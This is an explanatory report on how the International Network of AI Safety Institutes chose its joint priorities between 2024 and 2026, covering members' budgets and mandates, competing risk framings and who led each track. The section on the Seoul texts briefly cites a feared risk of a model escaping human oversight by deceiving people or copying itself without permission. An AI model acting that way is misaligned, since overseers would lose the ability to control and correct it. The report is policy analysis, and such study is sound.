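# How the International Network of AI Safety Institutes Settled Its Shared Priorities, 2024 to 2026

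## The network and the question of whose risks it put first

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that studies advanced AI, tests it or gives guidance on its safety. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), explained what a government gains from having one: technical staff of its own who can examine the newest models, and who have no financial stake in the result. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

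The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten member bodies. They come from North America (the United States and Canada), Europe (the United Kingdom, France and the European Union itself), Asia (Japan, South Korea and Singapore), Kenya and Australia. They differ widely in staff and budget. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, keeping the same ten members.

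Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair, and took up synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI generates or substantially alters), model testing and risk assessment. They ran three joint tests, the last in July 2025. In December 2025 they met in San Diego and confirmed the network's new name, and the United Kingdom became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on about testing. They published their first guide to best practice in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions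 in AI measurement* (2026).

### Frontier risk, present harm, and work that is neither

A government that sets up an AI safety institute has to decide which risks its staff should focus on first. Under the *frontier-risk framing*, the first concern is severe harm from the most capable models, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or a system that people can no longer control. TIME reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised both risks at the San Francisco meeting. The *present-harm framing* gives priority to harm already occurring, such as sexual imagery made without the subject's consent or scams that use cloned voices to take people's savings. A November 2024 fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, cited such harms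 as grounds for the network's work on synthetic content.

These views differ on which risks should come first. People who would start with weapons can agree that fraud ruins lives, but they think the police and the banks are already dealing with it, while hardly anyone besides the institutes can test a model for weapons knowledge. Those who favor starting with fraud can accept that a biological attack would be far worse, but they argue that fraud already has victims and that a public body should begin where it can measure the damage. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a harm that nobody has yet observed, and about the purpose of a small technical office.

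The word "safety" is too broad to settle whose risks the network put first. CSIS traced the official definition to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and noted that the risks it covers run from deepfakes to bioterrorism. People disagree about whether safety also includes ethics and bias. A government could therefore join a network for AI safety without taking a side. The US government announced work on both synthetic content and national security risks on the same day. NIST's fact sheet listed money for research on synthetic content under the network's name, as well as a new taskforce, made up entirely of US agencies, on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks.

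Cybersecurity fits either framing. When the UK and US institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, they measured its cyber capabilities alongside its biological ones. But computer break-ins and stolen passwords are also everyday crimes. When nine of the network's members tested AI agents (systems that plan steps and use tools to carry out a task) in 2025, they listed cybersecurity among "common risks".

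Fraud by agents is just as hard to assign to one framing. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the report of that 2025 test, gave two reasons for choosing fraud: criminals already use generative AI to write phishing emails, and agents may make fraudsters more capable. Each reason fits a different framing, and a single task, such as asking an agent to find a fake passport, provides useful evidence to supporters of both.

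Some of the members' joint work does not specify any harm. In February 2026 AISI summarised eight points of agreement among the members in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should fix the objective before they run a test, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and check their transcripts for errors. A team that tests for knowledge of nerve agents and a team that tests hiring software could both follow all eight. The members left open whether an evaluation should use a *risk model*, a stated account of how the property under test could lead to harm in the world, which would require the evaluator to name the harm.

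*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is of the same kind. The members wrote this guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. They gave cyber misuse as one risk a test could cover, and elsewhere used a firm's hiring application to illustrate a choice between metrics. Placing such a guide under either framing would be guesswork, so it needs a separate class, *method-only output*, which means joint work on how to test or report that takes no position on which risks matter most.

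A guide that covers only method can still favour some risks over others. The members warned in the guide that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. They also left out human uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than with, for example, an internet search. That omission matters more to an evaluator worried about weapons than to one worried about biased hiring.

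### How three vetoes can leave a reporting template

A short and cautious joint agenda looks like the product of bargaining. In an invented example, three members must choose one joint topic, and each vetoes any topic it likes less than having no joint work.

| Member | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | weapons tests; reporting template; no joint work; deepfakes |
| B | deepfakes; reporting template; no joint work; weapons tests |
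| C | deepfakes; weapons tests; reporting template; no joint work |

A vetoes deepfakes because its government considers them a police matter, and B vetoes weapons tests because it has no staff with security clearance. That leaves the reporting template, which no member ranked first and C ranked last. Under majority voting, the three would have chosen deepfakes, which B and C both ranked first. The template is a *lowest common denominator*, meaning an outcome of consensus bargaining that contains only what the least willing or least equipped member can accept.

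This result is fragile. If the members can adopt a package, A may accept work on deepfakes in exchange for weapons tests while B makes the opposite trade, and the joint agenda grows instead of shrinking. The network did adopt three topics at once. If a member can sit out a project, its veto matters much less. The United States took no part in the third of the three joint tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which coded what each of the ten institutes did in each test. The argument should therefore apply more strongly to statements that all ten have to sign than to tests that can go ahead without one of them.

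It is uncertain whether any member has a veto. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for making decisions, and compared it to a gathering of separate bodies. The best evidence that members can block one another comes from a proposal to rename the network. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members had discussed a new name that July but had not approved the change because some of them were opposed. The network had a new name five months later, so objectors could delay a decision for a while. It is unknown whether one objector would have been enough, or whether objectors could also delay a decision about research topics.

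The argument also has a logical gap, because a modest outcome is evidence of a lowest common denominator only if some member wanted more and gave way. If A, B and C had all ranked the template first, they would have ended up with the same template without anyone compromising. If members did give way, one would expect to find proposals that they weakened or dropped, and smaller groups of members working together on things the ten do not do as a group.

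### Four other explanations of a modest agenda

The members may simply have chosen to work together on what they do better jointly than alone. Adan, Guest and Araujo had recommended this in 2024, as one of three criteria for choosing topics. Languages are the clearest example, since each new member can bring speakers whom the others lack. If this explanation is right, joint work should be concentrated where an extra member adds something, members should supply their own languages, and work on severe risks should continue at home, with no sign that anyone tried to bring it to the network. The joint tests partly fit this explanation. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya handled Kiswahili, and Canada handled Cantonese and Farsi. But the members also tested agents in Telugu and Hindi, although they included no Indian institute, and the published documents do not show whether Canada chose its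 role or had few alternatives.

Secrecy could produce the same agenda even without a disagreement over priorities. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the two institutes' information by how much damage a leak would do. She concluded that they should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default, but withhold access to unreleased models and the results of tests on them, or share these only with particular allies. Her reasons were that AI companies often give access voluntarily and may withdraw it if their secrets spread, and that criminals could use the same methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. According to AISI, Canada's institute similarly argued in 2026 for as much openness as possible, except for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber test data.

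If secrecy kept severe risks out of the network's shared work, pairs or small groups of governments should still have tested for them, as they did in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the same pattern would appear if the network took up only subjects that every member accepted. Material on severe risks that is safe to publish, such as a paper on how loss of control might come about, can help distinguish the two explanations. The network could publish such a paper jointly if secrecy were the only obstacle, but not if a member objected to the subject.

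A third possibility is that the chair filled the agenda with work it already had. On the day the network announced its research agenda on synthetic content, NIST released the final version of its own guidance on that subject. NIST had already put a draft out for public comment, so the work must have been under way for months. The pattern recurred in 2026, when NIST stated in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the eight points of agreement reflect many of the US centre's ongoing efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests. The network's own guide of July 2026 is better evidence, since a US agency writing for a US audience has good reason to claim credit. That guide names a NIST document as the most notable of those it builds on. The United Kingdom had become coordinator by then, so if this explanation holds,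 having a finished draft seems to matter more than holding the chair. The explanation implies that joint outputs should resemble, in subject and even in structure, something a leading member had written earlier.

Finally, the members may have started with easy work on purpose. NIST described the first joint test as a pilot for broader ones. It covered general academic knowledge, false statements about supplied texts, and performance across languages. If that was the plan, each round should be harder than the last, and the tests should reach severe risks within a reasonable time. The members moved from academic questions to agents in eight months, which fits this explanation. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the one on agents, which fits it less well, although the members intend to give agents particular attention in their next guides. A harder test also does not always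 address a more severe risk. Testing whether an agent leaks a password takes more work to set up than a written quiz on weapons chemistry, but the harm at stake is far smaller. If the tests become harder to run but never address graver harms, that would count against this explanation.

Several of these accounts may be true, each explaining different outputs. A finished US guide could explain why the synthetic-content agenda was included, and pooling could explain the choice of languages.

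### How to class an output

An output is anything the members published or funded under the network's name. Its class depends on the harm or capability to be studied, measured or prevented, regardless of who led the work.

- If it names no harm, or names one only to illustrate a point of method, it is method-only.
- If the harm is severe and would come from the most capable models, it is frontier-risk work.
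- If the harm is already occurring, it is present-harm work.
- If the same task or text bears on both, it counts as both, and where an output has separable parts each part gets its own class.

This report classifies tests by their tasks rather than their stated purpose, and funding by its declared use. Seah and colleagues wrote that they wanted to learn how to test agents and that results were not their main focus. But the tasks they chose covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, so their test is classified under those risks. The first joint test named no harm to the public, so it is classified as method-only.

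Work by a few members on their own does not count as an output of the network, but it helps show what they pursue when they do not need ten members to agree. These projects covered different risks. The UK and US institutes tested Claude for biological and cyber capabilities. Singapore and South Korea followed up the agent test with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents handled sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee.

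As of October 2026, no minutes of the negotiations appear to be public. The interview about the failed name change is the closest thing to an inside account of the bargaining. AISI's two 2026 summaries record open questions, such as how flexible a template for test reports should be, but AISI did not say who took which side, and people from industry also joined the discussions. The members' motives therefore have to be inferred from the texts they signed, who led each piece of work, where the money went and what the tests contained. This evidence is good for establishing what the ten members agreed on but much weaker on what any of them gave up, and the lowest-common-denominator argument depends most on the latter.

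## Ten members with unequal staff and different mandates

A lowest common denominator depends on the least willing or least equipped member, and in November 2024 several members of the network could have been the least equipped. CSIS reported that October that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. The UK institute already had more than 30 technical researchers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found an institute, or something like one, in seven jurisdictions, all members of the network. It placed only the UK, US and Japanese institutes in the "first wave", defined as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

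The table gives each member's position around the time of the San Francisco meeting. Most entries come from CSIS, Araujo and colleagues, and *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. "Unclear" means that CFG tried to establish a figure but could not. A dash means only that the table has no entry, and the government may well have published the detail.

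| Member | Founded or announced | Host body | Regulatory powers | Budget | Staff | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nov 2023, from a taskforce of April 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | About £50m a year (Oct 2024) | Over 30 technical (May 2024) | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; autonomy; safeguards; effects on society |
| United States | Nov 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None | $10m for 2024/25 | About 12 in all (Oct 2024) | National security risks; testing; guidance, including on synthetic content |
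| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | €46.5m to set up | About 50 expected in the safety unit (Oct 2024) | "Systemic risk" from general-purpose models |
| Japan | Feb 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Unclear (Sept 2024) | — | Evaluation methods; standards |
| Singapore | June 2022; named as the safety institute in May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None | S$50m to set up (2022); since then unclear | — | Testing; safe model design; origin of AI content |
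| Canada | Funds pledged April 2024 | — | None planned | C$50m over five years (2024) | — | Evaluations |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None planned | — | — | Still being set (Oct 2024) |
| France | Mid-2024 | Two public research bodies, Inria and LNE | None | Unclear (Sept 2024) | — | Evaluation research; innovation |
| Kenya | No institute announced (Oct 2024) | — | — | — | — | — |
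| Australia | No institute announced (Oct 2024) | — | — | — | — | — |

CSIS and CFG drew different conclusions from similar budget figures. CSIS saw a strong basis for cooperation because most members had around $10 million a year, with the United Kingdom an outlier. CFG warned that the funding gaps might give some institutes more influence than others.

The sums are hard to compare because the EU and Singaporean figures were for setting up. Only three members have figures that resemble a yearly budget: about $65 million in the United Kingdom, $10 million in the United States and, if Canada spends its money evenly, about $7 million there. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the UK institute's budget at around ten times that of the US one, but that ratio compares the UK's initial £100 million with a single year of US funding. On yearly figures the ratio is between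 six and seven, which is still a large gap when members have to build a joint test.

### The United Kingdom: many researchers, voluntary access

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the UK institute, its parent department employed one AI researcher. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) later reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May 2024 there were more than 30, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, in which Hogarth also gave the June 2023 figure. These counts exclude policy staff. In February 2024, a minister put the institute and the government's AI Policy Directorate together at roughly 200 officials, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

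Hogarth recruited from the companies whose models he wanted to test. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. The institute's main performance measure was its staff's combined years of frontier AI experience, which totalled 168 in January 2024. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists ARC Evals and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI, among the institute's early partners.

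No other member could contribute as much to a joint test. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. The institute used automated question sets, sessions in which specialists tried to get harmful help from a model, and human uplift studies. It had also published Inspect, free software for running such tests, which other governments already used.

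The British institute had no authority over the companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. TIME reported that British officials first asked for the trained parameters of the companies' models, and the companies refused. The officials then settled for testing through a chat interface, on the companies' own computers, in return for a promise that the companies would keep no logs of the tests.

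In May 2024 a House of Commons committee praised the institute's recruitment but expressed "major concern" that it could not examine developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By January 2025 the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch, according to TIME.

The institute's access depended on the companies' goodwill, so it had good reason to refuse any joint programme that shared unreleased models or unpublished results among ten governments. It could offer staff, software and tests of models already on the market to the network at much less risk. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

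### The United States: a small office in a standards agency

NIST writes measurement standards and technical guidance and does not regulate companies. The US institute, which was part of NIST, had around a dozen staff in October 2024 and worked in offices that TIME described as moldy. Its funding was less secure than the UK institute's because Congress decided it each year, whereas the UK government had promised, according to CFG, to hold yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The Biden administration had requested another $47.7 million for 2025 for the institute and other AI work. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote to Congress asking it to authorize the institute in law.

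The senior staff came from several fields. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run a team at OpenAI and helped invent a standard method of training models on human judgments. According to FedScoop, the Commerce Department appointed four others with him in April 2024: a Stanford political scientist, an economic development official, the head of a university AI division and a former deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office.

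The institute's access to AI developers was a major advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and most of the leading developers are US companies. In October President Biden ordered it to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. It could also consult a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations. NIST's earlier guidance already had readers abroad, including in Japan, which had matched its own guidelines for business to NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

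The institute could not share much of this with the network. It could not give classified tests to the nine other members, and its annual budget made it hard to promise long projects. It also had only a dozen people, so it could not run many tests at once. Guidance documents need far fewer staff, and NIST was used to writing them. The United States therefore had practical reasons to prefer shared guidance, however it ranked the risks. The office, renamed in 2025, is still part of NIST.

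### The European Union: a regulator among researchers

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. No other member had a comparable role. Under the Act, the office had to ensure that a code of practice for developers of the most capable models was ready by May 2025. Following the code would be voluntary, but Araujo and colleagues explained that companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law, while others would have to prove compliance in a more burdensome way.

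This gave the European Union something to offer that researchers alone could not. If the network agreed on how to test a model, the AI Office could write the method into the code, which would give companies a strong reason to use it. Almost all the affected developers were American, so CSIS, in Washington, advised the US government to use the network to influence the safety practices that the European Union might later apply to them.

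Because of its legal role, the office could hardly sign a text that contradicted a law it was about to enforce, or agree that a risk named in the Act was outside its concern. CFG also expected the office to have trouble winning companies' trust, since a developer may hesitate to show its weaknesses to a body that can penalize it.

CFG went further and argued that the AI Office was not an AI safety institute. The European Commission had given it that role after designing it for something else, and CFG suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific body. Araujo and colleagues also treated the office as distinct, but noted that it had an AI safety unit, planned to evaluate models and already worked with other institutes on technical questions.

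The office's vacancies probably mattered more for joint work in 2024 than its label. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientist. The US institute had hired Christiano within 74 days, by CFG's count. The office could contribute legal work and, before long, perhaps 50 staff, but it could not easily lead a technical project that autumn. It still represents the European Union in the network.

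### Singapore and Japan: tools, guidance and coordination

Singapore made an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its safety institute. The center dated from 2022, and two of its subjects, testing and the origin of AI-generated content, were close to topics the network later took up. Singapore could also contribute Project Moonshot, a set of tools for testing language models, and some experience attacking a frontier model to find its weaknesses. CSIS counted Singapore, along with the United States and the United Kingdom, among the mature members that could take on more of the work.

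But Singapore's center had to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI, CFG noted. The center could readily accept tests that help a business choose or improve a product. An agenda that dealt only with catastrophic misuse would have served less of its mandate.

Japan's institute was a coordinator. The government set it up under a science council in the Cabinet Office and housed it in an agency of the economy ministry, with the task of gathering knowledge from companies and universities, surveying the field, examining evaluation methods and helping to write standards. Araujo and colleagues reported that it had explicitly ruled out research and development of its own and planned to use evaluations that other institutes had built. (CFG did class its role as research and development, but the tasks it listed were the design of evaluations and research into possible standards.)

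An institute of this kind can make one country's guidance usable in another, as Japan had done with NIST's framework. It can also check whether a test makes sense in Japanese or to a Japanese company, but it would have to hire people to build a new test for weapons knowledge. Common terms and reporting formats would have required little work from Japan and suited its mandate exactly. Both countries remain active members.

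### Five members with a new institute or none

Canada had funding and an agreement with the United Kingdom, announced in May 2024, that made it possible for the two countries' institutes to share expertise and lend each other staff. South Korea had chosen an engineering research organization to host its institute and, TIME reported, helped pay for the network's research on synthetic content. Canada opened its institute days before the San Francisco meeting and South Korea days after it, so neither had a settled team to offer while members were setting the agenda. Both institutes now take part in the network's work.

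France had expertise in Inria, which does computer science research, and LNE, which tests and measures products. Together they planned shared testing equipment, new evaluations and a recurring evaluation campaign. But the French government put more weight on innovation. It was also about to host the next AI summit, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit. Araujo and colleagues thought France might start a second wave of institutes that would pair safety with the benefits of AI and so appeal to developing countries. France founded a national institute for AI evaluation and security in early 2025.

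Australia and Kenya could contribute through universities, officials and knowledge of their own societies, but neither had a team that could run a large test. CSIS suggested that they take specialized roles, and hoped that developing countries would notice risks that the existing members had missed. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, and Kenya remains a member.

In 2024 Adan and colleagues proposed handling these differences with two tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members with votes, and countries whose efforts were only beginning would be non-voting associates. Adan and colleagues also suggested that methods for testing national security risks might go only to institutes whose governments already shared intelligence and had secure facilities.

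These two dividing lines would have split the members differently. Australia had no institute, but it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Japan and Singapore had working institutes but are outside the alliance. Access to a dangerous test might therefore have been given to a country that could not run it and denied to one that could.

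Capacity and secrecy had narrowed the agenda before the members bargained over risks. Work involving all ten could not use classified material or unreleased models, and some members had almost no staff to spare for it. Tests of published models, common definitions and advice on reporting were all possible within those limits. This weakens the argument that the agenda reflected only the preferences all members shared, because Kenya could have wanted weapons tests as much as the United States did and still have had no one to conduct them. It does not explain why the better-equipped members did not go ahead under the network's name, since CSIS described the default arrangement as consensus or opting in.

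### Whether staff background predicts priorities

One might expect an institute's priorities to reflect what its staff know. An institute full of researchers from AI companies and safety non-profits would put weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control first, while one run by standards officials would prefer questions of method or harms that are easier to observe.

The UK institute looks like the best case for this. It hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks". But the order of events is awkward for the theory. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told the heads of three AI companies that he wanted to discuss the risks, and obtained their agreement to let his government test models before release. The department had one AI researcher the following month. The government had picked the problem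 before it hired the team, and then looked for people who could work on it. (The company heads may still have influenced Sunak, since they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.)

The institute's first priorities were also broader than its staff's experience would suggest. In November 2023, when its team already had a combined 150 years of frontier AI experience, the government planned to have it evaluate privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as loss of control. In February 2024 Hogarth limited the work on misuse to chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. The first results, in May, covered those subjects, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not effects on society.

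Staff changes are only a partial explanation. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, left her post as a research director in early 2024, but at the same time Hogarth hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead research on societal impacts. When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute in 2025, he told the UK Parliament that its work did not center on deciding what counts as bias. He also said the new name reflected the priorities the institute had always had, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plans.

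The US case fits less closely. Christiano came from safety research, and Axios (2024) reported that his job was to test the most advanced models that raise national security concerns. His colleagues had more varied careers, and the institute's plans were similarly mixed. It intended to address both near-term and long-term problems and to work on detecting synthetic content. But NIST's usual work and the president's orders would be enough to explain this mix, whoever worked there.

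The European Union and Japan count against the theory. The AI Office had a legal duty to deal with systemic risks before it had anyone to lead its safety unit. Japan's institute did no research of its own. Even so, CFG found that both had expressed concern about severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, as the UK and US institutes had. If background decided priorities, these four bodies should have disagreed more than they did.

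France and Singapore fit the idea, because France's measurement laboratory chose evaluation campaigns and Singapore's center for digital trust chose the origin of content. But these facts concern the host bodies and are weak evidence about individual staff. Canada, South Korea, Kenya and Australia had no settled teams in 2024 on which to test the idea.

There are too few cases for a firm conclusion, but a member's legal mandate and host body seem to predict its stated priorities better than its recruits' careers do. Staff background better predicts what a member could do about those priorities. For example, Japan's institute could share the UK institute's concern about biological weapons, but it would have had to borrow the test for that risk.

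## How three topics were chosen between Seoul and San Francisco

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Statement of Intent, the network's founding document. The statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024) lists steps their institutes "may" take together, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, building tests and data sets jointly, and keeping research secure. The leaders also intended to "define priorities", but they named no specific risk, lead member or deadline, so a government could sign without knowing whether its institute would work on weapons, deepfakes or testing software. Germany and Italy signed but later took part only through the European Union, while Kenya joined the network without signing.

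The United States was the organizer from the start. Raimondo announced a future meeting there when she announced the network, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were much more specific the next day. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in The World and Japan Database, described two severe risks. A model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK Government's *New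 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* led with this plan. All ten future members of the network signed the ministers' statement.

The task of setting thresholds for frontier risks therefore had a target date before the network had its own agenda, but the ministers did not assign it to the institutes. They planned to work on it with companies, academics and civil society. They asked the institutes for shared data sets, shared good practice and common guidelines for testing, with allowance for different languages and cultures. The network's work on testing followed this request closely. According to the UK Government, sixteen AI companies had separately agreed to take input from governments and institutes when setting their own thresholds.

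Synthetic content appears in neither Seoul text.

### From September to the opening day

On 18 September, the US government announced the dates of the San Francisco meeting. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) said the meeting was meant to "align on priority work areas" but named no topics. In an Associated Press interview that day, carried in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, Raimondo named the risks of synthetic content and malicious use. She also thought every country should be able to agree that applying AI to nuclear weapons or bioterrorism was bad. The Associated Press expected the experts to discuss how to tell when a system is capable or dangerous enough to need guardrails, which is close to the threshold question from Seoul.

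Five days before the announcement, staff from the US institute met researchers and campaigners to prepare for San Francisco. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organizations, including RAND, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Participants discussed benchmarks, testing and risk assessment, which covered two of the eventual topics, and raised malign uses of synthetic content as a research priority. They also asked for the network's purpose to be made clearer. Some wanted the institute to work on harms from current uses of AI, such as biased language models or failures in a water supply, as well as security risks.

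By 17 October, the US institute had made one topic public in NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content A Call to Action* (2024), which called synthetic content a focus of the coming meeting. Donald Trump's victory in the November presidential election came too late to explain that choice.

When the meeting opened on 20 November, NIST described synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment as topics that "stand to urgently benefit from international coordination". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers can build many products.) The members had called the meeting to align on priorities, but they had set them before they arrived. They had already finished their first joint test, outlined a research agenda on synthetic content and agreed on a statement about risk assessment. They still had to decide how to govern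 the network, how often to meet and what to prepare for Paris.

### What outside researchers wanted instead

Two think tanks published advice for the meeting. Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended work on evaluations, information sharing and standards. Under standards, they singled out safety frameworks, documents in which an AI company sets out the precautions it will take as its models reach particular levels of capability. Many companies had promised in Seoul to publish one by the Paris summit, but Adan and colleagues knew of only three that had: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

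Adan and colleagues argued that there was little consensus on what such a framework should contain, and that the institutes had the technical skill to help. Institutes could measure whether a given precaution reduced a given risk and work out how to check that a company was keeping its promises, which would make it easier to tell a serious framework from a superficial one. The proposal concerned severe risks, but much of the work it sought from the network was on methods like these. Adan and colleagues wanted to leave the question of how much risk is acceptable out of the network's scope, because they considered it a matter of values more than of evidence.

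CSIS focused more on the order of work. It recommended that the network start with a few projects members could finish soon and a research agenda covering its technical work and guidance, then develop a common approach to testing in the medium term. It also suggested a list of the specific risks members would test for, which would have forced them to choose between the framings or at least show that they wanted both.

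The members partly followed this advice. They adopted a joint mission statement, as CSIS had suggested. Both think tanks had also recommended cooperation on evaluations. The table lists proposals from Seoul and from outside researchers that the members had not adopted, or had adopted only in part, by the time the meeting opened.

| Proposal | Who made it | Position on 20 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
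| Thresholds for severe risks | Ministers in Seoul | No separate track |
| Shared expectations for company safety frameworks | Adan and colleagues | No separate track |
| Monitoring, defining or reporting AI incidents | Leaders in Seoul; Adan and colleagues; participants in the September session | No separate track |
| A list of specific risks to test | CSIS | No list in the US announcement |
| A research agenda for the whole network | CSIS | An agenda for synthetic content only |
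| Secure channels for sensitive information | Adan and colleagues | Information sharing as a general aim, with no channel |
| A secretariat and joint funding | Adan and colleagues | A US chair; pledges for research on synthetic content |

The think tanks were probably too late to change much. CSIS discussed a letter of 21 October in its paper, so it published after NIST had named synthetic content. Lateness does not explain why thresholds and incident monitoring were left out. The leaders had listed incident monitoring in May, and the outside experts raised it again in September.

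TIME reported that the UK institute was hosting a conference in San Francisco that week, separate from the network's, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, to speed up the design and use of frontier safety frameworks. This fits the lowest-common-denominator argument, but the United Kingdom might equally have preferred a smaller meeting from the start, and there is no public record of it proposing the subject to the other nine members.

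### Who took the lead

The countries that led the testing track were mostly those with the capacity to do so. Technical experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first joint test. Britain and Singapore also had software to contribute, Inspect and Moonshot, which slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list as the track's testing tools. The slides also list Japan among the track's leading countries as of November 2024, although NIST credited only the other three with leading the first test.

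Japan's part is clearer in the second test, which it led with Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) described Singapore as co-lead of the whole track in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. Japan's institute was a coordinator with a small technical team, which made it an unlikely leader on capacity alone. But the second test compared models across languages, and Japan could lead because it had something the test needed. The Korean slides include a Japanese data set, AnswerCarefully, among the test's materials.

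The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) credits the EU AI Office and the United Kingdom with coordinating the joint statement on risk assessment. They seem to have worked together because the office could use an agreed method in its code of practice, and the United Kingdom had the technical staff that the office still lacked.

The choice of leaders for synthetic content is the hardest to explain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) names Australia and Canada as co-leads, but neither had an established institute in November 2024. Singapore would have been the natural choice on expertise, because its center already studied the origin of AI content. South Korea had pledged more money for the research than any other government, while Canada was not among the funders that NIST listed. NIST named no leaders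 for this topic in November 2024, so the two countries may have taken it on later.

They may have led because they were interested in the topic, but the main evidence of their interest is that they volunteered to lead, so this explanation is circular. The members may also have wanted to share out the leading roles. Seven of the ten led or coordinated something in the three tracks. The exceptions were Kenya, South Korea and France, and France already had the Paris summit to run. Leading a research agenda, which needs less equipment than a joint test, would also fit the kind of specialized role that CSIS had suggested for Australia.

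The arrangement also resembled one that Adan and colleagues had proposed. They warned that if members with different priorities and skills tried to do everything together, they might settle for the lowest common denominator, and recommended working groups of the members best suited to each subject. With three tracks under different leaders, members didn't all need to have the same first choice, so one with no interest in watermarks could work on testing.

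### Whether the chair brought its own work

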